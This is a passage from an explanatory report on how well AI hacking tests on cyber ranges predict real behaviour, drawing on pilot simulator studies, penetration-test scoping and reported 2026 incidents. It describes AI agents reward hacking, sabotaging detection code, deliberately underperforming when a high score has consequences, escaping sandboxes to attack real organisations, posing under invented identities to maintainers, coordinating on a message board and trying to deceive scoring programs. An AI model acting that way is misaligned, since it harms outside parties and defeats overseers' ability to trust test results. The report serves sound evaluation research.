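Congress acted only after the Colgan Air crash of 2009. The resulting law led to a requirement that airlines provide stall and upset training in simulators by 12 March 2019, more than 22 years after the board's recommendation. The simulators have to meet the modelling standards for full stalls described earlier, and Ranaudo explains that test pilots who have stalled the same aircraft or a similar one take part in the evaluation. He also reports that the FAA advises against using a simulator for upset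 training if it responds differently from the aircraft.

That advice works only if someone knows where the simulator is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents an automatic system, acting on a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The standard procedure was to switch off the electric motor that adjusts the tail and adjust it by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that its MAX simulator software had been unable to reproduce some flight conditions and said it had corrected the software. The New York Times reported in *Boeing 737 Max Simulators Are in High Demand. They Are Flawed* (2019) that the simulators did not reflect the great force needed to turn the wheel at high speed.

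Airlines did not have to use a MAX simulator to train pilots who already flew the older 737, so the simulator error did not cause the crashes. But it would have taught pilots who later practised for the same failure in a simulator that the wheel was an easy remedy at speeds where it might hardly move. The simulator could be accurate in ordinary flight and still have this fault, because pilots rarely turn the wheel by hand at high speed unless something else has failed. A sandbox tester should likewise check the fallback routes as well as the main one, for instance by disabling the agent's usual tool and checking that the alternatives are as hard to use as on a real network.

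### Emergencies that pilots expect

Pilots usually know what is coming in a simulator check. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether this matters. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that appear in regular training: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both in the form used in training and in a less predictable form.

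When emergencies came in the familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had often practised the responses but had little practice in recognising when to use them.

The variation among pilots matters as much as the decline. Pilots who performed almost identically on the familiar test differed widely when surprised, so an airline could not have used that test to identify the ones who would struggle. If surprise had lowered every pilot's score by the same small amount, the airline could have subtracted that amount from the familiar test's score.

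Landman, Groen, van Paassen and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty pilots recovering from stalls in a simulator had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. In a later experiment, Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised in unpredictable and varied scenarios did better in a surprise test than those who had practised in predictable ones.

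The flight 587 investigators also saw a hint of this. On their first attempt at American's exercise, four of the six pilots said the upset had surprised them, and five used the wheel and rudder almost simultaneously. By the last attempt, when they knew what was coming, they typically pressed the pedal at least a second later and used slightly less of both controls. They had also practised by then, so surprise may not explain the change.

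Training can work in a surprise emergency that closely resembles the drill. In 1983, Ranaudo was flying a NASA aircraft with 17 passengers when an engine began to surge in cloud just after take-off. He shut it down and landed safely, and he credits years of practising the same emergency in a simulator. This is one pilot's memory of a success, but it is consistent with the experiments.

All the experiments took place in simulators, where even a surprised pilot knows that nobody will die. Pilots' performance may therefore differ more between a familiar test and a real emergency than it did in these experiments.

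### Shortcuts that agents learn in training

An agent can learn a bad habit in training, though not from a sandbox test. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in a simulated environment, a program scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If a programming environment checks only whether the tests pass, a model can earn a full score by altering the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. Such an environment makes the wrong response look effective, as American's exercise did.

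In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) studied whether the habit spreads. They gave a model documents describing such shortcuts, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real programming environments where the shortcuts worked. The model learned to use them, and it also began to misbehave on tasks that had never rewarded misbehaviour. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

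This is better evidence for a learned habit than the flight 587 investigation could provide, because the researchers controlled the training and could compare models. It is still limited, because they chose environments they knew to be exploitable, told the model about the shortcuts in advance, and observed the resulting behaviour in further tests rather than in ordinary use.

They also found a remedy that resembles American's revised exercise. When the training instructions said that the shortcut was acceptable in that environment, the model kept taking it but misbehaved 75% to 90% less elsewhere. This may be because the model no longer associated the shortcut with breaking the rules. The dead controls might similarly have done American's pilots less harm if their instructors had told them about the delay, though nobody has tested that.

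How often an agent takes shortcuts also depends on the test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 took shortcuts in 30.4% of its runs on one set of research tasks but in only 0.7% on a larger and more varied set. METR suggested that the rates might differ because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Neither rate is a safe estimate for another environment, and newer models may behave differently from o3, so a tester has to read the logs of the model being tested.

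Some shortcuts are legitimate in a test of hacking ability, because finding an unintended way in is part of the skill. An agent that exploits a misconfigured router has done what a real attacker would do, even if the designer wanted to measure something else. But if the agent edits the file that records its score, it has used a shortcut that exists only because there is a test. The tester should exclude successes that rely on the test itself, and can report the realistic ones separately.

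### Agents that recognise a test

The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study knew when they were being tested in the familiar way, and AI models can often detect tests too. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, against 0.92 for people. Both scored higher on transcripts of an agent at work than on transcripts of conversations.

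Some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that training o3 to stop secretly breaking rules or withholding information reduced its rate of such behaviour in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned about whether they were being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, awareness of a test made covert behaviour less common and unawareness made it more common. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

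Those figures concern whether a model misbehaves, whereas a sandbox test of hacking usually measures whether it can do something when told to. In such a test, it matters whether the model recognizes that it is being tested if it has a reason to do badly. In one of Schoen and colleagues' environments, o3 found a document saying that developers would not release models that did too well in chemistry, and it deliberately answered some chemistry questions wrongly. Such a score understates the model's capability. A tester can look for this by removing any mention of the consequences of a high score and repeating the runs.

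Recognizing a test can also raise an agent's score without cheating. An agent that recognizes a capture-the-flag puzzle knows that someone has planted a weakness, so it has reason to keep searching, whereas an attacker on a real network can't be sure there is anything to find. *AgentCyberRange* showed how much such knowledge can help by comparing instructions with and without hints. To adapt Casner and colleagues' design, a tester could put the same weakness in a familiar puzzle and in an ordinary-looking company network, give the agent the same instructions and budget for both, and compare its success rates. If the agent does much better on the puzzle, the puzzle score overstates how well it would do on a network that doesn't look like a test.

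### A wrong habit and a wrong score

Flight 587 is evidence that simulator training can teach a wrong habit, which changes what the pilot or agent does outside the simulator. Casner and colleagues' experiment supports a different conclusion, that a test can give a misleading score even if it has changed nothing about the person or model that took it.

The aviation evidence is stronger for wrong scores than for wrong habits. Casner and colleagues gave pilots the same kinds of emergency in expected and unexpected forms, and the pilots looked more capable in the expected form than they were when surprised. The experiment does not show that their training had harmed them, because without it they might have done worse in both forms. Flight 587 is evidence of a wrong habit, but it is based on one pilot's history and a finding about what the exercise could have done. The position is almost reversed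 for AI agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues produced a wrong habit experimentally, but nobody can yet say how much recognising a test changes a typical hacking score.

A tester who finds a shortcut has to distinguish the inflated score from any habit the agent learned in training, because they need different remedies. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs on a range, and a third of those successes came from reading a password the designers had accidentally left in a log file. The tester deletes the file and repeats the runs, and the agent succeeds in 45%. That is more than the 40% left after subtracting the shortcuts, because in some runs the agent found a proper route once the password was gone. Repeating the test corrects the score, but if training taught the agent to search for leftovers of the test instead of attacking the network, it still has that habit, and only its developer can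 remove it.

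## Setting the scope and recording the attack paths it rules out

Deleting a leftover password closes a route that existed only because of the test, whereas penetration testers often have to avoid routes that real attackers use. The scope of a test is the set of systems, people and attack paths that it includes. Clients exclude some of these for good legal and safety reasons, but anyone who relies on the result has to know which ones.

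### Agreeing what the testers may do

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers agree on the rules and goals with the client and get management's written approval.

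The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a guide by experienced testers, separates two parts of that agreement in its *Pre-engagement Interactions* section. The scope defines what the testers will test, and the rules of engagement define how they will test it.

Penetration testers need permission before they start, since the same attack without it would usually be a crime. Under PTES, the client must first sign a document that states the scope and acknowledges that testing can make systems unstable. The testers also check that the client owns every address on the target list, because a wrong one might belong to a hospital. Some clients don't want to supply a list, because a real attacker would have to find the systems. PTES says this would be ideal, but that the legal risk matters more. The list therefore gives the testers information that an attacker would have to work for, and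 also limits them to the systems on it.

The agreement covers methods as well as systems. It may ban particular tools, or limit how far the testers may go in guessing passwords once they have broken into a machine. Some rules make the testers' work easier. When they examine many systems together with the client's security staff, the client may agree not to block their traffic, although it would block a stranger's.

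The contract also fixes the start and end dates, and many clients allow attacks only at certain hours. The fee also limits the work. In PTES's example, a client pays $100,000 for tests of 100 addresses, or $1,000 each. If another client pays $1,000 for a test of one critical application, the testers face far more work for the same money and have a reason to do it less thoroughly. Two tests with equally broad scopes can therefore differ greatly in depth. The same is true of two cyber ranges if one gives the agent a tenth as many tokens per machine as the other.

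Finally, the two sides agree on when to stop. Scarfone and colleagues suggest stopping at a certain level of access, or when the next action would cause damage. To show that they could have taken medical records, testers can take a screenshot of the database's structure without opening a record. This protects the patients but leaves the theft untested. A security team that missed the break-in might still have noticed someone copying a million records.

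### What clients usually rule out

Clients often forbid or restrict attempts to deceive their staff. The most effective lies may be ones that no employer wants told in its name, so PTES requires written approval for each kind of story. Privacy laws, especially in the European Union, also limit what testers may do with information about individuals. Scarfone and colleagues add that targeted employees may be embarrassed, and that the client should use the results to improve security, not to single people out.

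A client has no legal authority to permit an attack on the systems of a company that hosts its website or stores its data. That company has to agree separately, and it may refuse. A cloud provider may keep several customers' data on the same equipment, so an attack on one customer's part could expose the others.

In fiscal 2021, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that the Defense Department was storing highly sensitive, classified data in commercial clouds under contracts that did not let it independently test the vendors' infrastructure. Its red teams could test the department's side but not the vendors' infrastructure, although the data's safety depended on both. DOT&E recommended renegotiating the contracts. Several contractors had offered to let its testers work alongside their own, which DOT&E welcomed as a first step but did not consider equivalent to an independent test.

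Denial of service, which means overloading or crashing a system so that nobody can use it, is an obvious attack to exclude because it does the damage that the client wants to prevent. PTES recommends trying it on an identical copy of the system. Some clients keep all testing off production systems, which do the organisation's daily work, because an attack that goes wrong there could stop a service or expose personal data. But Scarfone and colleagues warn that a copy usually differs from the original in some way, so testers who work on the copy can miss weaknesses. A cyber range is even less like any particular company's network, since it usually doesn't copy a real one.

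Physical entry can put testers in danger. PTES tells them to ask whether the guards carry weapons and may use force, whether local law allows lock picks, and whether other organisations share the building. Scarfone and colleagues recommend giving the guards a way to verify that an intruder is a tester.

### How real breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) helps show which of these exclusions matter most. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, mostly from 2025. Attackers first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, by phishing in 16%, by abusing login credentials in 13% and by pretexting in 6%. Pretexting means inventing a situation, often over the telephone, to trick someone into letting the attacker in. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the report's 19-year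 history that vulnerabilities were the leading route.

A test that forbids deceiving staff leaves out phishing and pretexting, which together account for about 22% of breaches. The rule excludes a larger share of breaches for financial firms than for manufacturers. Phishing is the way in for 20% of breaches at financial firms, almost as many as software vulnerabilities (22%), but for 13% at manufacturers, where vulnerabilities account for 38%.

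The order is reversed for suppliers. Verizon found third-party involvement in 61% of breaches at manufacturers, 34% at financial firms and 48% overall. These figures can't be added to the ones for entry routes, because a single breach can involve both a supplier and a software vulnerability. The figure for the "human element", which Verizon found in 62% of breaches, can't be added either, because it also overlaps with the others.

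Ruling out stolen credentials also affects later steps of an attack, not just the first. Credential abuse was the way in for 13% of breaches but occurred at some point in 39%, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. A cyber range that starts the agent inside the network but contains no carelessly stored passwords omits a method that attackers often use after they get in.

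None of these percentages can correct a test score directly. If phishing is the way in for 16% of breaches, a test without phishing doesn't necessarily understate an attacker's success rate by 16%. An attacker who can't phish may get in through an unpatched server instead, or may have no other way in. The data also leave out failed attacks, so they don't show how often any route works.

Breach figures are even less useful for judging some exclusions. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone obtains data without authorisation, which usually doesn't happen in a denial-of-service attack. Its breach figures would therefore look much the same however often attackers took services offline. For a hospital that fears losing its systems more than its data, a low share among breaches doesn't justify leaving denial of service out of a test.

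### One agency and two routes

In 2024, CISA published a detailed account of a red-team attack that would have led to very different conclusions under different permissions. The team tested a large US federal agency for about eight months in 2023, working with the agency's defenders for the last three. The test was part of a programme called SILENTSHIELD, whose assessments begin without warning and imitate a long campaign by a foreign state's hackers.

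The team first got in through a web server the agency had not patched. From there it took over the whole group of servers running the Solaris operating system, including some that held sensitive data, and kept that access for months. But it found no credentials for the Windows network, where the agency's staff worked, and could not get into it.

Meanwhile, the team had looked up employees who regularly dealt with the public and sent some of them phishing messages. One person's response gave the team access to a Windows workstation. It then found passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share, some of them unchanged for more than eight years. The team eventually used these to take control of the entire Windows network, including its most sensitive systems. It also used the agency network's trusted links to other federal organisations to reach a machine belonging to one of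 them. The defenders noticed nothing during this phase.

The table shows what the same findings would have looked like under narrower scopes.

| Permitted paths | What the testers would have reported |
|---|---|
| Internet-facing systems, no deception of staff | Full control of the Solaris servers but no way into Windows |
| Deception of staff, no attacks on internet-facing systems | Full control of the Windows network |
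| Both, within the agency | Full control of both, with undetected movement between them |
| Both, plus connected organisations | All of the above and a machine at another organisation |

Under the first scope, the agency could have concluded that separating its Solaris and Windows systems had protected most of its network. Under the third scope, it would have known that this was false, but not that its partners were exposed. CISA notes that regular assessments rarely test paths between organisations because of who owns the networks, what their legal agreements allow and how little suppliers disclose.

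The first row is a reconstruction, and it may understate what the narrower test would have revealed. A team without permission to phish would have had more time for the Solaris route. CISA thinks a real attacker could probably have continued that way, by guessing passwords for a long time or obtaining stolen ones elsewhere. Once the team was inside the Windows network, it found accounts with weak passwords. The result "No way into Windows" therefore depended on the time spent as well as on the agency's defences.

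Timing also affected the first route. The agency left the server unpatched for three months, then took more than two weeks to apply the patch after the team reported the problem. A test that began after the patch could not have used that route. Such delays appear to be common. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to be exploited.

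Few testers could copy the whole design. US law lets CISA test federal civilian systems without notifying the agencies that run them in advance or getting their permission. The connected organisations were also federal civilian bodies, which presumably made it easier to follow the attack across the boundary. A private firm would need permission from each of its client's partners to do the same.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another assessment, at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure, in which phishing failed. Employees opened what the red team sent them, but this did not give the team access. The team got in through a web shell, a program for controlling a server remotely, left over from an earlier programme in which outsiders had looked for flaws. A ban on phishing would have hidden little in that test, but a test that allowed only phishing would have missed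 the way in. So a tester can't tell from the type of exclusion alone how much it will hide at a particular target.

### Ways around an exclusion, and their costs

If testers may not deceive staff, they can start with the access that a successful deception would have given them, which is called assumed access. In the internal tests that Scarfone and colleagues describe, the client usually gives the testers an ordinary user's account and the information such a user would have, and the testers try to get further from there. This is cheap and safe, and it lets them spend their limited time on the later stages of the attack. But the test no longer measures how likely an attacker is to get in.

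The result also depends on which access the client grants. In SILENTSHIELD, footholds on an unpatched Solaris server and on a Windows workstation gave access to different parts of the network. A client who had granted access only to the Solaris server would have got a reassuring result about Windows, while starting only from the workstation would have revealed little about the server. When a test covers both external and internal attacks, Scarfone and colleagues put the external part first, so that testers don't attack the perimeter with knowledge they gained inside.

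A client can also wait and help the testers only if they get stuck, which testers call a leg-up. At the agency, for example, a team stuck among the Solaris servers could have received an ordinary Windows account. Unlike assumed access, a leg-up preserves the evidence that the team failed to get across by itself in the time it had. But every later finding depends on the help and has to be accounted for in the same way as findings after a reset in a military exercise. The record also has to show how much help the testers received, because a password for one workstation helps much less than a map of the network.

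Financial regulators have done the most to reduce the exclusions themselves. The Bank of England launched CBEST, its scheme for testing banks and other important financial firms, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, specialists first study who would be likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then build scenarios from this research and carry them out against the firm's live systems, while only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. The scope is therefore based on likely attacks rather than on which systems the firm finds it convenient to offer.

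The EU's later Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo such a test on live production systems at least every three years. Technical standards that followed in 2025 require the attack phase to last at least 12 weeks and allow leg-ups when the testers can't advance. The act also addresses the problem DOT&E had with cloud vendors. When a supplier's technology supports a critical function, its contract with the firm must require the supplier to take part in these tests.

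These tests can break live systems, and months of secret work by skilled people cost more than a week of open testing. Scarfone and colleagues explain that covert testers have to work slowly to stay unnoticed, and that they identify fewer weaknesses because they need only enough to reach their goal. Threat intelligence can also make a test too narrow. If the specialists expect criminals who use phishing, the testers may neglect a less common route that would have worked.

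If testers may not attack a path, an examiner can instead read the relevant settings, contracts and access lists. This takes less effort than an attack but provides weaker evidence. At the agency, it could have revealed the trusted links to other organisations without anyone crossing them, but it would not have shown that an intruder could use those links unnoticed. Scarfone and colleagues recommend combining such examinations with tests, partly because tests are less likely than examinations to find weaknesses in policy and configuration.

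### What a closed range leaves out

In a cyber range, testers can allow some attacks that a penetration test usually has to rule out. Nobody is harmed if an agent crashes a simulated payment system or copies a million invented medical records, so the tester can let it carry out those steps in full. A range with good monitoring could therefore provide better evidence about those steps than a penetration test.

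A closed range usually contains only the machines, with no employees who might give away a password, no suppliers with access to the company's network, and no public internet from which to download a tool or buy stolen credentials. A penetration tester who isn't allowed to phone the help desk can still record that it exists, but a range may not have one.

These omissions make the test too hard for an agent that can use people, suppliers or outside services, but make no difference for an agent that can't. At the agency, a range that reproduced only the machines would have contained the Solaris route but not the employee who responded to the phishing message. An agent as good as CISA's team might have stalled where the team did and received a score that didn't measure its ability to deceive.

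Granting initial access has the opposite effect if the attacker in the threat model could not obtain it. Many ranges both leave out the outside world and start the agent inside, so the two errors partly cancel out. Three quantities determine which is larger:

- *e* is the chance that the attacker in the threat model obtains the access that the test grants.
- *r* is the agent's success rate on the closed range from that starting point.
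- *f* is its success rate from the same starting point on a network that also has people, suppliers and outside services.

The real success rate is then *e* × *f*, while the rate measured on the range is *r*. The range overstates the agent's capability when *r* is larger than *e* × *f*, or equivalently when *e* is smaller than *r* / *f*.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs on the closed range (*r*) and would succeed in 60% (*f*) if it could also write to staff and use outside services. The range's score matches the real success rate when the attacker's chance of getting the initial access (*e*) is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%. At 30%, the real rate is 18%, so the range's 40% is far too high. At 90%, the real rate is 54%, so 40% is too low. For a dishonest employee who already has the account, *e* is 100%, so only the omissions matter and the range's score is 20 points too low. For an agent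 that can't use what the range omits, *f* equals *r*, and the score is too high whenever the initial access is uncertain.

The calculation assumes that getting in and getting further are independent, but they may not be. A phishing message that an employee reports will put the defenders on alert, which lowers *f*. An employee's mailbox may contain useful information, which would raise *f*. Also, *f* may not be larger than *r*. An agent that has the option of deceiving people may choose it when it should not, and spend its budget on messages that nobody answers or that lead to its discovery.

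Testers will find *e* the hardest to estimate. They can't use Verizon's 16% for phishing, because it is the share of successful breaches that began with phishing, not the chance that a phishing campaign succeeds. The proportion of employees who click in a phishing exercise is closer, but still too high. At the critical infrastructure organisation, for example, people opened what the red team sent, but the team still did not get in. Verizon also reports that the median success rate in simulated attacks by voice or text message is 40% higher than by email, so an estimate based on email alone may be too low for an agent that can make telephone calls.

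The tester can measure part of *e* by starting some runs outside the range's perimeter. These runs test only the technical routes, so for a bank, where phishing is about as common a way in as software flaws, they would miss a large part of *e*. The threat model may also assign the first step to someone else. If a criminal gang does its own phishing and then gives the agent a working account, *e* describes the gang, and it doesn't matter that the agent can't deceive anyone.

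### Keeping a record of the missing paths

A sandbox designer can keep the kind of record that a good penetration test produces. For each attack path the range leaves out, the designer records the reason and whether the attacker in the threat model could use that path. For each thing the range grants, the designer records how that attacker would get it. Someone who later has to judge what the score means for a different kind of target can then tell which errors still apply. For example, Verizon found third parties involved in 32% of healthcare breaches and 61% of manufacturing breaches, so leaving suppliers out of the range may be a smaller fault in a test about a hospital than in one about a manufacturer.

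Testers can use the logs to add to the record with almost no extra work. If an agent tries to write to an employee who does not exist, or to reach an outside address that the range blocks, the attempt shows that the agent would look for that path, but not that the path would have worked. If agents try to write to nonexistent employees in half of their runs, the tester has a good reason to add simulated staff before adding more machines. A lack of attempts is weaker evidence, because an agent that has worked out that the network is empty has no reason to try.

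The record should also distinguish paths that are absent from paths that exist but are forbidden by the instructions. If the range has a simulated help desk and the tester tells the agent to leave it alone, an obedient agent will score lower than an equally capable one that ignores the instruction, so the score measures obedience as well as ability. A penetration tester who broke such a rule would risk prosecution, which is why clients can rely on signed rules. But agents have already attacked real systems outside their tests, so a sandbox designer who wants to rule out a path should remove it or block it technically.

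## Checking the predictions against what AI agents have done on real systems

In July 2026, AISI gave agents on two cyber ranges internet access so that they could download tools, and some agents used it against real people and organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that summer. These cases and a few authorised trials on live systems provide a first check on the predictions drawn from exercises, simulators and penetration tests.

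### AISI's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. The institute carried out the runs to compare an existing range with a new one. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden string. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. The instructions included no rules on how to use the internet. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

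AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

Ordinary confidence intervals would be wrong for these rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

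Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report on the most serious case. The agent searched the internet for words connected with its task and found an open-source software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then invented a second person to vouch for the change and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access, and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this and used its invented reviewer to support the denial, but a maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

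The test was partly at fault. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. AISI thinks that models turn to more transgressive methods when a task is nearly impossible. But this can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

AISI adds that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It also can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

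### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions through an internal service for installing software, which they also used as a message board.

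Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR at OpenAI's invitation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that between 10 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

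The faults in this test mattered even more than those in AISI's. There were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because nobody can exploit the software through the specified weakness.

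Most agents had already worked out the hidden string they were supposed to capture. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to deceive the program. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained the string, so the attack did not raise their scores.

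OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigation covered and could redact what it considered confidential. The investigators had six days on the premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The investigators' account of the motives behind the break-in is therefore less certain than the break-in itself.

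### Trying a path, succeeding and knowing it is real

These incidents could show that agents try a path the test was meant to exclude, that the path works, or that the agents know the target is real. The evidence is strongest for the first. Of 533 agents that had been active on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

How often agents try depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Six runs in 141,000 is a far lower rate than AISI's 10 in 122, but Anthropic was looking for break-ins to real systems, whereas AISI counted any unsanctioned action. AISI had also deliberately given agents internet access and set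 some of them a task that looked impossible, so neither figure can be taken as the rate for another test.

AISI has since studied the behaviour in simulations, without exposing anyone to it. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target trusts. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off during the tests.

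GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3% in the simulation and its 1 run in 35 (2.9%) on the live internet measure different things, because the single July run did not complete a supply-chain attack. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that the simulation predicted real behaviour well. The simulation is good evidence that Astra is more ready than its predecessor to attack this way under the simulated conditions, but weaker evidence that the attack would work, because a real maintainer refused the malicious code in July.

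The agents had mixed success. AISI's agents failed in their most serious attempts, but AISI acknowledges that several came close and that stopping them depended on human vigilance. OpenAI's agents did get into Hugging Face. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. In a separate test by Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website because the fictional target's name happened to match a real address.

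These successes show that agents can break into some real systems, but they don't give a success rate. OpenAI says a variety of other attempts failed but doesn't say how many.

The agents' beliefs are the hardest of the three to establish. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was an outside company and that attacking it was beyond their task. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic said in July that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

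In later experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run after editing what it had seen. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model without the preceding task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

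The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack, because the company was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. The model stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from the same point.

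Hugging Face's servers were real whatever the agents believed, so breaking into them is evidence of ability. An agent's belief about whether a system is real matters when a tester wants to know what the agent will do without being told to. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The result can't show whether they would have held back on the real internet.

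### Authorised work on live systems

The incidents were accidents, so nobody had arranged to measure how well the agents performed. In a planned test, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere set ten professional testers and several AI agents to work on a live university network of about 8,000 machines (Lin, Jones, Jasper and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, which coordinates several agents at once, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals.

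ARTEMIS's reports were valid 82% of the time. It gave more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with programs that need a graphical display. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. The network was real, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed activity they would otherwise have blocked. The trial resembled a passive range in that respect, so it can't show how ARTEMIS would have done against staff who were trying to stop it.

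AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of AISI's own cloud systems. The target was a staging copy, where engineers try out changes before they reach the working system. It had the same detection systems as the original but no real data or users. AISI assumed an attacker who already had a researcher's access to one machine, and tried three methods. In the first, a model read the source code and reported weaknesses. In the second, an agent attacked the copy by itself. In the third, a security researcher steered the model and approved each action before it ran.

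Code reading, the first method, produced the most reports of serious flaws, but experienced engineers found that many were less serious than the model reported or impossible to exploit. It was the easiest method to start but took the most human time. The other two methods both found the five-step route to other users' data. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, not counting staff time.

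The UK government has also tried such models, on a larger scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used models to search their public code. The teams identified 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per weakness. The full cost was higher, because this figure leaves out the people who checked the results. The 407 also include weaknesses that the organisations already knew about or had protected in other ways, and the centre doesn't say how many were new.

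This was mostly code review, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent could have attacked the services without being caught. The centre notes that a high benchmark score does not necessarily lead to finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. It found that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used. The ARTEMIS results support this, since Lin and colleagues' other agents did much worse on the same network. A sandbox test that runs a model in simple supporting software may therefore understate what a better-organised attacker could do with that model.

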